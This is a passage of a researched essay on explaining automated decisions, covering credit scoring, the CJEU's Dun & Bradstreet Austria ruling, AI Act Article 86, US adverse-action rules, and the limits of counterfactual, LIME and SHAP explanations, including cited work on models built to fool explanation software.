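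She proposes that organisations publish their rules in general terms and that experts give people free help in using them. She describes an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program would treat that person as having earned A$750 every fortnight, including those with no income, when they were entitled to benefits, and might send them a bill. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their bills were wrong without a separate explanation of each one.

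The free experts would resemble welfare caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, a state senator complained that people got refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a person to ask which form or signature was missing. A caseworker who sees hundreds of refusals can also notice patterns that a single claimant would miss.

This works well when the general rule is the real one, as it was in Australia. When the system is a neural network, Vredenburgh would allow the organisation to explain its decisions with a simpler rule that approximates the network. Suppose the simpler rule agrees with the network on 95% of applicants. The other 5% include people whom the network refuses but the simpler rule would approve. They have the most reason to complain, and the simpler rule cannot explain their refusals. Vredenburgh recognises that rough explanations can mislead, and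 her answer depends on what is at stake. If a decision could seriously harm people or deny them an entitlement, she would forbid procedures too opaque for people to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, she would accept rougher explanations as long as the competitors are equally well informed.

Gaming is a smaller worry. Cofone and Strandburg's four conditions rule out much of it, and Vredenburgh adds that people who know what produces a good outcome have a reason to work on that. A university ranking that counts sports facilities, by contrast, encourages universities to build gyms whether or not they benefit students. Her point is sound, but she also wants organisations to disclose their rules. An applicant who knows the lender's rule will still see that staying put earns her a point. A lender that objects to this could count something else.

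A more serious concern is that requiring explanations can make decisions less accurate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understood, and that doctors may sensibly prefer an accurate opaque system to a less accurate one that they can explain. Cordasco and Véliz make a related argument against Vredenburgh's kind of right in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. They argue that an explanation must be true and independently checkable to support self-advocacy, but that in some decisions people have to discover the criteria as they go. For example, a panel choosing a research director may recognise the best candidate by qualities it had not thought to list. If it must give reasons that an outsider can verify, it may end up counting publications. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that requiring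 full explanations everywhere would make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right by itself.

Cordasco and Véliz seem right about the research director. The invented lender's case is different, because it fixed its criteria before anyone applied and would lose no accuracy by explaining them. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that people are sometimes owed a full explanation for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. The Houston teachers' claim fits easily under legality, because it rested on the legal protection of their jobs.

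In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg make a broader objection. According to MINT Research's summary, they argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes part of this. Explaining why the state cut off someone's benefits does little good if that person cannot appeal.

### Are people any easier to see into?

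Human loan officers are opaque too. A loan officer may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve his loan for that reason, and later sincerely say she approved it because his finances were in order. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well people can account for their own decisions. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to ask AI systems for more transparency.

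The first premise is plausible if transparency means access to the process inside a person's head or a machine. But an applicant can ask a loan officer which rule she followed, or appeal to her manager. Zerilli and colleagues do not want to take these options away from people judged by algorithms, and they support a right to explanation. They object to demands for a system's inner workings, and would rather have systems give the sort of practical reasons that people give one another. Vredenburgh also asks for rules and reasons, and she expects them from human officials too, so the charge of a double standard hardly applies to her argument.

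It may sometimes be fair to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that this is justified in two kinds of situation. Scale seems to be another reason. An applicant whose loan officer dislikes people who move house may get a different officer next time, but if the lender's formula penalises moving, it does so at every branch.

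People seem to ask for more explanation from algorithms than from one another, and not always for good reasons. Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people wrongly believe they understand how others decide. If so, the mistake may be asking for too little explanation from judges and recruiters.

### What people ask for, and what they take away

There is less research than one might expect on what refused applicants want to know. Complaints are a useful but unrepresentative source. The people who complained about their SCHUFA scores wanted to know which factors had moved the score, where a recorded date came from, and what a flat had to do with money. In Houston, the district's list of frequently asked questions included why it could not recalculate a score. These people asked about criteria, data and reasons, and some wanted a correction more than an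 explanation.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what people understand when they get a lot of information in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They worked with human resources (HR) experts to develop a dashboard that shows how fairly a program suggests vacancies to different groups of job seekers. During the design work, participants repeatedly asked to run their own queries as well as see prepared results, though most were HR staff and few were job seekers.

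The researchers then gave the dashboard to 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. The data described 10,000 invented candidates, with biases by age, gender and language fluency built in so that the researchers knew the right answers. Participants took a test of their understanding twice, and the median score was 39.6% after a tutorial and 43.2% after they had used the dashboard. Even so, most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. How well they thought they understood the fairness measures depended on how familiar they already were with such measures, and was unrelated to their test scores. HR employees and job seekers performed about equally.

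People can evidently find a bias without understanding the statistics that reveal it, much as the car dealer could predict the lender's decisions without knowing how it made them. The study gives less support for asking people whether an explanation was clear, because their answers may mainly reflect how confident they were beforehand. Yet researchers often ask such questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, cites an earlier review in which the questionnaires mainly covered perceived transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A participant can rate an explanation highly on all five and still be wrong about why the system refused her.

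Understanding a decision is different from feeling fairly treated. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts read one of five kinds of explanation, covering, for example, similar cases, the influence of each input or the results of an audit. The explanations generally improved understanding, but whether people judged a decision fair depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the kind of explanation. This is a second-hand account of a single experiment, so it deserves some caution.

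Explanations are worth the trouble even if, as such results suggest, people who are refused will feel unfairly treated anyway, because a person who understands a decision sometimes ought to think less of it. A patient who had struggled for years to get care, and then learned that a program had ranked her by what her care cost, would have had good reason to call the ranking unfair.

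## What the law requires to be explained

Organisations in the European Union and the United States have legal duties to explain some of their decisions. To enforce these duties, judges and regulators have to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. Their standards differ, so a letter that satisfies American law might not satisfy a European court.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her how the assessment worked.

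The dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm had sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It claimed anything more was a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court held that CK could not tell from this how the firm had arrived at her score. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused because it thought the firm had told her enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

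CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive the data the firm had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The invented lender also has such intervals, since it counts only whole years at an address. The expert also wanted her to see other people's scores from the same period so that she could check this information. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion advising the CJEU, the expert wanted her to see at least 25 comparable cases, with the names left in.

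The firm sent CK information showing that her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had refused her because the firm's assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore had good reason to want a check. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU what the firm had to tell her, and the CJEU answered on 27 February 2025.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

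CK's claim rests on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 forbids organisations to make decisions about people solely by automated means if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person affected to learn that such a process exists, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to know what consequences to expect.

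One company had scored CK and another had refused her, so each might have said that the other was responsible. As Richard de la Tour recalls, the CJEU had dealt with this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. It also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. An organisation might then argue that an applicant who asks about her score because she wants a loan is abusing the right.

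The CJEU has decided that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. It reasoned that people could not make full use of their right to contest a decision if they did not understand the reasons for it. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, one of the GDPR's introductory passages, but not in Article 15(1)(h) or Article 22, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in a 2017 article that the GDPR gave people no such right.

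CK can therefore demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The judges arrived at this phrase partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech and Polish texts have words that can mean "procedure" and "principles". The judges likewise combined the translations of "meaningful", some of which are closer to "useful" or "relevant".

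The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must give the criteria that produced the decision, so the CJEU has in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement. The invented lender could not meet this standard by telling the applicant that it looks for "financial reliability and personal stability". If the Vienna court confirms that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result the firm sent CK, the firm will have to explain the difference.

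The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. CK could not use either to contest the decision, even if it were accurate. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is complicated. CK must be able to understand which of her data the firm used and, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

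The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find an explanation clear enough if the firm told CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the lender's statement about the missed payment. The CJEU does not decide such disputes itself, so it left the Vienna court to work out what CK should receive.

Richard de la Tour had also wanted CK to be able to verify that the method and criteria described to her had really led to the result. The CJEU left this requirement out of its answer. The invented lender's false letter about credit cards would break the CJEU's rule, but the applicant could not know that. Under Richard de la Tour's test, the lender would have to give her something she could check, such as the points for each input. His test seems better suited to someone who sees only one decision. Under the CJEU's version,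 the applicant can still use her general right of access to check the data, so she could at least discover that someone else's missed payment had been recorded as hers.

### When the formula is a trade secret

Austrian law had a general rule that people could not see information about themselves if this would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may release all or part of the information, but it should not withhold all of it.

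Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts of this kind, because people are not entitled to see the algorithm. A lender can tell an applicant that a missed payment cost her the loan without revealing much to its rivals.

The Houston judge, who left SAS's equations secret, had no such procedure to apply. A judge following the CJEU's approach could examine the equations privately, probably with expert help, and decide what a teacher needed to see.

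### When a person makes the final decision

If the lender's program only recommends a refusal, and a loan officer considers the whole file before she decides, the decision is not solely automated, so the applicant may have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

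Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text. Under Article 86, people have a right to an explanation of a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, evaluate students and determine eligibility for public benefits. It also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but Article 86 does not cover those.

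Under Article 86, the person must ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system, for an explanation. CK would ask the phone company, whereas under the GDPR she made her claim against the firm that scored her. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds most when a person made the final decision.

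The system's role can matter a good deal to the applicant. If the lender explains that the program only recommends and the officer may overrule it, she knows she can tell the officer about a hospital stay, which the program would ignore.

The date from which she can use this right is less clear. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of Chapter III, which contains the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the general date did not change. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has no separate date, so formally it has applied since August 2026.

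Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. The lender could therefore argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, and that legislators who changed so many dates could have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

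The lender's other objection may be stronger. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the systems' designs change significantly on or after that date. "Operators" includes deployers, and the exemption is not limited to particular duties, although the Act's prohibited practices remain prohibited. Read literally, Article 111(2) would excuse a lender that uses today's scorer from Article 86 even after December 2027, until the scorer's design changes significantly. An applicant therefore should not count on Article 86 yet. Public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls Article 111(2) a grace period, but it has no fixed end for a private company that never significantly redesigns its system.

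### American refusal letters

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant an adverse-action notice that either states the specific, principal reasons or says that the applicant can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

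But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The official commentary on Regulation B allows it to write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must name the factors that actually counted, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. This rule would not have entitled the man who asked what his flat had to do with his finances to an answer.

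The lender also has some choice about which reasons are "principal". Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The refused applicant got 6 points for income, −3 for missed payments and 2 for years at her address. If those who only just passed averaged 6, −1 and 1.5, she falls short only on missed payments, so the lender names those. If all applicants averaged 7, −2 and 5, she is 1 point behind on income, 1 on missed payments and 3 on years at her address, so the lender lists years at her address first. The rule and the refusal are the same, but the applicant may draw different conclusions about what to do next.

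The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, published guidance on how the duty applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders who base credit decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, and that they cannot excuse themselves by saying they do not understand their own models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) states that lenders using AI may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if it does not contain the real reasons. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent her money would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history".

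On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one from 2023. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports the bureau's view that guidance is generally not binding and creates no substantive rights. If that is right, withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender that uses a neural network still has to give specific reasons, but it has less official advice on how specific they must be. The bureau is also cutting back on enforcement, so it may be less likely to act against a lender that sends a vague letter.

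### Six letters to one applicant

The three standards are easier to compare when applied to letters the invented lender might send. For the GDPR, suppose the program alone refused the applicant. For Article 86, suppose a loan officer decided based on the score, and the article already applies to the lender. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules, and a court could disagree.

| What the lender sends | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit rules |
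|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our pass mark." | Not enough | Probably not enough | Not enough |
| "Missed payment." | Probably not enough, as she cannot tell what other data counted | Not enough, as it leaves out the program's role | Enough |
| "We scored your income, missed payments and years at your address. Without the missed payment, or with one more year at your address, you would have passed." | Probably enough | Enough only if the lender adds what the program's role was | Probably enough |
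| The scoring rule with her own figures filled in | Probably enough, as this rule is short | Enough only if the lender adds what the program's role was | Probably not enough unless the lender picks out the principal reasons |
| A list of a neural network's million weights | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| "Too many credit cards" (untrue) | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |

The American letter is quick to read, but the applicant would not learn from "missed payment" that another year at her address would get her the loan. She would learn this from the third letter, and she could act on it without knowing any statistics.

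The scoring rule meets the GDPR's requirements better than the CJEU's remarks about formulas might suggest, because the judges objected to a complex formula and the lender's rule is one line long. Richard de la Tour also thought that companies could choose to disclose their algorithms if they explained them. SCHUFA nearly does this by publishing its points, but people could not learn from the points alone which of their data SCHUFA had recorded wrongly.

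### Do any of these laws require the mechanism?

The CJEU wrote that people have a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in an automated decision. But it rejected a detailed description of all the steps, and suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. The counterfactuals in the third letter do not disclose the mechanism, because they are equally true of the rival lender's program.

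The judgment could be read more strictly, since a lender that adds up points and leaves this out of its explanation has arguably not described the "procedure" it actually applied. The lender could add the information in a sentence because its rule is so simple, but there may be nobody who could write the equivalent sentence for a neural network. Requiring one would in effect ban such networks from making credit decisions, and nothing else in the judgment suggests that the CJEU intended this. The more natural reading is that a company must explain how it used someone's data and what difference the data made.

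The other two laws require less explanation of how the program works internally. An American lender has to name the factors that affected its decision but doesn't have to explain how they affected it. Article 86 concerns the role a system plays in an organisation's procedure, which a lender can describe without knowing how the system turns its input into its output.

Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, which could include a model's code and weights. If the model is a neural network, the authority would still have to work out what its weights do.

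## Explanations computed from a model's inputs and outputs

An engineer can test whether a missed payment affected a neural network's output by removing it from the input and rerunning the network. Software can test many other changes to an applicant's details in the same way, and it works with almost any model. The applicant can't run this software on the lender's scorer, so the lender decides which software to run and which results to send her. These choices matter even when the rule is as simple as the invented lender's.

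### Three changes that would have got her the loan

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that organisations give people counterfactuals for automated decisions, whether favourable or not. They define a counterfactual as a change to a person's details that would have led to a different decision, with all other details held constant. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. One attraction is that a company can provide counterfactuals without disclosing how its model works.

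To find one, a program searches for the altered details x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x stands for the person's real details, f for the model and y′ for the output she wants. The squared term grows as the altered details miss that output, and d measures how far they are from the real ones. The number λ sets how much a miss counts. The program searches, raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. Training works in much the same way, except that it adjusts the model's weights, whereas this search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the person's details.

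The refused applicant was one point short. An income of €35,000, a third year at her address or a clean payment record would each have been enough. The smallest of these changes depends on d, because whoever chooses d has to decide how many euros are equivalent to a year.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies (its median distance from the median) and adding up the results. Suppose applicants typically vary by €5,000 in income, half a missed payment and two years. The extra income then has a distance of 1, the clean record 2 and the third year 0.5, so the program picks the third year. If incomes typically vary by €20,000 instead, the extra income has a distance of only 0.25 and the program picks that, even though the applicant and the rule are the same.

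A poorly chosen distance can produce impossible suggestions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes to one weak student's inputs would have given him an average prediction. With a distance that ignored how much each input varies, the program returned an exam score of 20.6 instead of 18.3 and a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, on a scale that normally stops around 4. With the distance they recommend, it returned an exam score of 34.9 and left his grade average unchanged. The program also returned fractional and negative values for race until the researchers limited it to the two values in the data. Without a similar limit, the lender's program might return a fractional number of missed payments.

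Wachter and colleagues think that several counterfactuals are often more helpful than only the closest one. But there may be far too many to send. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) report more than 100 for each person in a well-known German credit dataset with 20 inputs. Someone, usually the lender, has to choose among them.

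The best explanation to give depends on what the applicant wants to do. If her bank recorded a payment as missed by mistake, she needs the explanation that mentions the missed payment, so that she knows which entry to check. If the record is right, she cannot undo the missed payment, and the explanation about the third year is more useful because she can reach it by staying where she is. She may or may not be able to get a raise of €5,000.

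Researchers use the term "recourse" for changes that a person could make to reverse a decision. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) argues that the cost of a change is subjective, that changes take time, and that one change can cause others. Suppose the applicant finds a job in another city that pays €35,000. She now has the income given in the counterfactual, but the move reset her years at her address to zero. She scores 7 − 3 + 0 = 4, one point less than before, and would need €45,000 to pass.

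The counterfactual was still true because it held her address constant. Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out how one input affects another, partly because an accurate causal model is hard to build and explain. That omission is reasonable for someone checking her records for errors, but much less so for someone deciding whether to move. Beretta's thesis includes an interactive tool that lets people change the inputs and explore the results. The applicant could have used it to check whether the new city would change the decision before she accepted the job.

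Counterfactuals can also reveal discrimination, but they cannot rule it out. For two Black students, the law school program returned counterfactuals with a higher exam score and a different race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. For the White students, it changed only the exam score, although their predictions came from the same network. A student who saw only a changed exam score could not conclude that race was irrelevant.

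### Dividing up the points

A feature attribution divides an output into contributions from each input. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, does this with a local surrogate, which is a model fitted around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant, has the original model score each one, and fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to the copies that resemble her most. The multipliers in that sum are the explanation. On the lender's scores, LIME would find 2, −3 and 1, because the lender's rule is already a weighted sum.

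When the lender's rule is not a straight line, LIME's answer depends on how close the copies are to the applicant. Suppose the lender gives no further points for income above €60,000, and someone who earns €55,000 asks how much their income matters. If all the copies earn within €5,000 of that, LIME finds a multiplier of 2. If the copies are spread evenly from €20,000 to €90,000 and weighted equally, it finds about 1.2, because extra income adds no points for the many copies above €60,000. Whoever runs LIME decides how close the copies have to be.

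SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, and replaces the baseline's details one at a time with the real applicant's, measuring how much the score changes at each step. The change from each detail can depend on the order of replacement, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. These averages, called Shapley values, always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so programs use shortcuts or estimates.

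With the lender's rule the order makes no difference, and each contribution is simply

weight × (applicant's value − baseline value)

For example, this is 2 × (3 − 4.5) = −3 for income when the average is €45,000. The table compares the refused applicant first with the average applicant and then with someone who was only just approved.

| | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
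| Refused applicant | €30,000 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average applicant | €45,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Contributions against the average | −3 | −1.5 | −2 | −6.5 in total |
| Barely approved applicant | €30,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Contributions against the barely approved | 0 | −3 | +2 | −1 in total |

The main reason depends on the comparison, as it does in American refusal letters. It is her income when she is compared with the average applicant, but the missed payment when she is compared with the barely approved one. In the second comparison, her two years at her address count in her favour. Both sets of contributions are correct, so a lender that tells her "the main reason was your income" should also tell her whom it compared her with.

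She can't learn from either set how to get the loan. She might take the −3 to mean that she has to earn €45,000, although €35,000 would be enough. She might take the 0 to mean that income doesn't matter, although earning €5,000 more would get her approved.

Contributions are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose that years at an address earn points only for people who have never missed a payment. The refused applicant then scores 3, and the barely approved one still scores 6. SHAP starts from the barely approved applicant. If it adds the missed payment first, the score falls by 3 and the two years then add nothing. If it adds the two years first, the score rises by 2 and the missed payment then lowers it by 5. The averages are −4 for the missed payment and +1 for the two years. SHAP assigns +1 to the refused applicant's time at her address, although even twenty years there would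 earn her no points with a missed payment on her record.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor who could make this sort of mistake with a model that predicts heart disease. Age contributes −0.22 to the prediction for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the younger patient if he were ten years older. But in one of their examples, raising only a patient's age lowers his predicted risk, even though the contribution of age seems to be higher for older patients. The doctor's conclusion is guaranteed to be right only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate amount for each input, as the lender's original rule does.

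Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to a decision about one person, made by a model with twelve inputs. According to a version of SHAP, the first input contributed strongly, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and so needn't give the same results, but they point out that the organisation giving the explanation can then choose what to measure.

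They also compared two versions of a model for breast cancer data, one 96% accurate and the other trained on randomly assigned diagnoses. SHAP's explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. The explanations could still be faithful, since the badly trained version also turns inputs into outputs in some definite way. But a patient could not use such an explanation to judge whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

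### Rules that people can read directly

SHAP works best on additive models, which people could often understand without it. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, made a similar point in an account of a 2023 talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who worked with Bordt on the 2022 paper. She wrote that researchers can prove these methods work in simple cases but can offer few useful guarantees for the large neural networks that people most want explained.

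Cynthia Rudin argues in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can read. These include short decision trees, points systems like the lender's, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Readable models don't need an explanation computed afterwards, which may misdescribe a model even if it usually agrees with it. Rudin also disputes the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate.

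Her case is very strong for the invented lender. If the applicant had the rule, she could work out by hand all three counterfactuals and the result of moving to another city. She could compare herself with any baseline. She could also see that nothing about credit cards affects the decision, which no single counterfactual would have told her.

The case for readable models is weaker for images, sound or long texts, where complex models can be more accurate, as Finale Doshi-Velez pointed out at the 2022 panel. Even a readable rule leaves some questions unanswered, as the complaints about SCHUFA's published points showed. Many people also struggle to read a model that experts consider simple.

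### What readers may conclude, and what they do conclude

Each kind of explanation supports some conclusions and not others. For the refused applicant, the differences are roughly these.

| What she receives | What she can conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfactual about the third year | This change alone would have got her approved | Years at an address count most, or no other change would have worked |
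| LIME's multipliers | Roughly how the score changes for applicants close to her | The same multipliers apply to very different applicants |
| SHAP's contributions | How SHAP divides the gap between her score and the baseline's | An input with a contribution of zero could not have got her the loan |
| The rule | How the lender would score anyone | The rule is fair, or her recorded details are correct |

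These conclusions hold only if the lender computed the explanation honestly and from the model it actually uses. Even then, people often conclude too much. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of a model that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression for half of them and a decision tree for the other half. Both kinds of model are readable, so the researchers could make sure that every explanation was faithful.

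Each participant saw four explanations: a bar chart of how important each input was to the model overall, a chart of how the prediction for one person changed as two inputs varied, a counterfactual, and the model itself, as a formula or a tree. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the statements. For example, the bar chart showed that blood glucose was the most important input, but not whether a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk.

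On the statements that the explanation settled, 85% of participants were right about the two-input chart and 68% about the bar chart, but only 53% were right about the counterfactual and 50% about the model itself. They did much worse at recognising what they could not infer. They did best with the counterfactual, but even then only 39% answered correctly. Participants tended to assume that the inputs it mentioned were the most important. The refused applicant might likewise hear about the third year and decide that the lender cares most about stability, although a year adds only one point and a missed payment deducts three.

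Participants who drew unsupported conclusions from the bar chart or from the model itself were more confident than those who realized they couldn't tell. They also rated the two charts as easier to understand than the counterfactual and the model.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more likely to mislead. The evidence for that comparison is imperfect, because the statements differed from one kind of explanation to another and some may have been harder. Someone confused by a counterfactual might also choose "cannot infer" for that reason and be marked right. Less confident participants did not choose this answer significantly more often, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out. There is stronger evidence that participants inferred too much overall. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but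 participants chose it less than twice on average. Many loan applicants are therefore likely to read more into a faithful explanation than it contains.

### When the lender has something to hide

The participants in that study at least received explanations from researchers who had no reason to mislead them. Bordt and colleagues distinguish such cooperative situations from adversarial ones, where the two sides have opposing interests. A company that develops a program for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand its mistakes. A bank that has refused someone a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant cannot use to contest the refusal.

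A lender can mislead an applicant using only true statements. Suppose nurses, who move often, accuse the invented lender of penalising people who move. The lender could send the refused applicant the counterfactual about the missed payment and leave out the one about the third year. If she asks for a full list of contributions, it could compare her with the barely approved applicant, so that her years at her address appear as two points in her favour. In a comparison with the average applicant, they would count as two points against her. Every number in the letter would be correct, so the letter would be harder to challenge than a false one under the CJEU's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

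A less scrupulous lender could design its model to deceive the explanation software. Günther and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues showed how to do this with LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on invented applicants, some of whom look unlike any real person. LIME might, for example, invent someone with 1.4 missed payments. A model that can recognise the invented applicants can score them by a harmless rule while scoring real people by race. LIME or SHAP may then report that the decisions depend on the harmless rule. In 2021 Slack and colleagues showed that counterfactuals can be manipulated too.

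A regulator could limit selection by fixing the method and the baseline in advance. If every lender had to compare refused applicants with those it had barely approved, lenders could no longer pick whichever comparison suited them in each case. Bordt and colleagues correctly argue that there is no principled way to show that one plausible method is more correct than another, but a regulator doesn't need to find the one correct baseline to prevent this.

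A lender could still choose, from several models that make nearly the same decisions, the one whose explanations look best. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data, and the models agreed on 94% of their predictions. For one patient, both models made the same prediction, but SHAP gave a different explanation for each model.

Bordt and colleagues think that an outside examiner would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly than by testing the explanations. Researchers found the bias in the American health-care algorithm by testing its decisions. But an examiner's findings would not tell a refused applicant what to do next. Bordt and colleagues also conclude that a society unwilling to give lenders this much discretion should require readable models or otherwise restrict which models lenders use, and this conclusion is more useful to her.

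### Would explanation cards help?

In a more conciliatory proposal, Günther and colleagues, including Bordt and von Luxburg, suggest that organisations attach an "explanation card" to each explanation, stating what the reader can and cannot conclude from it.

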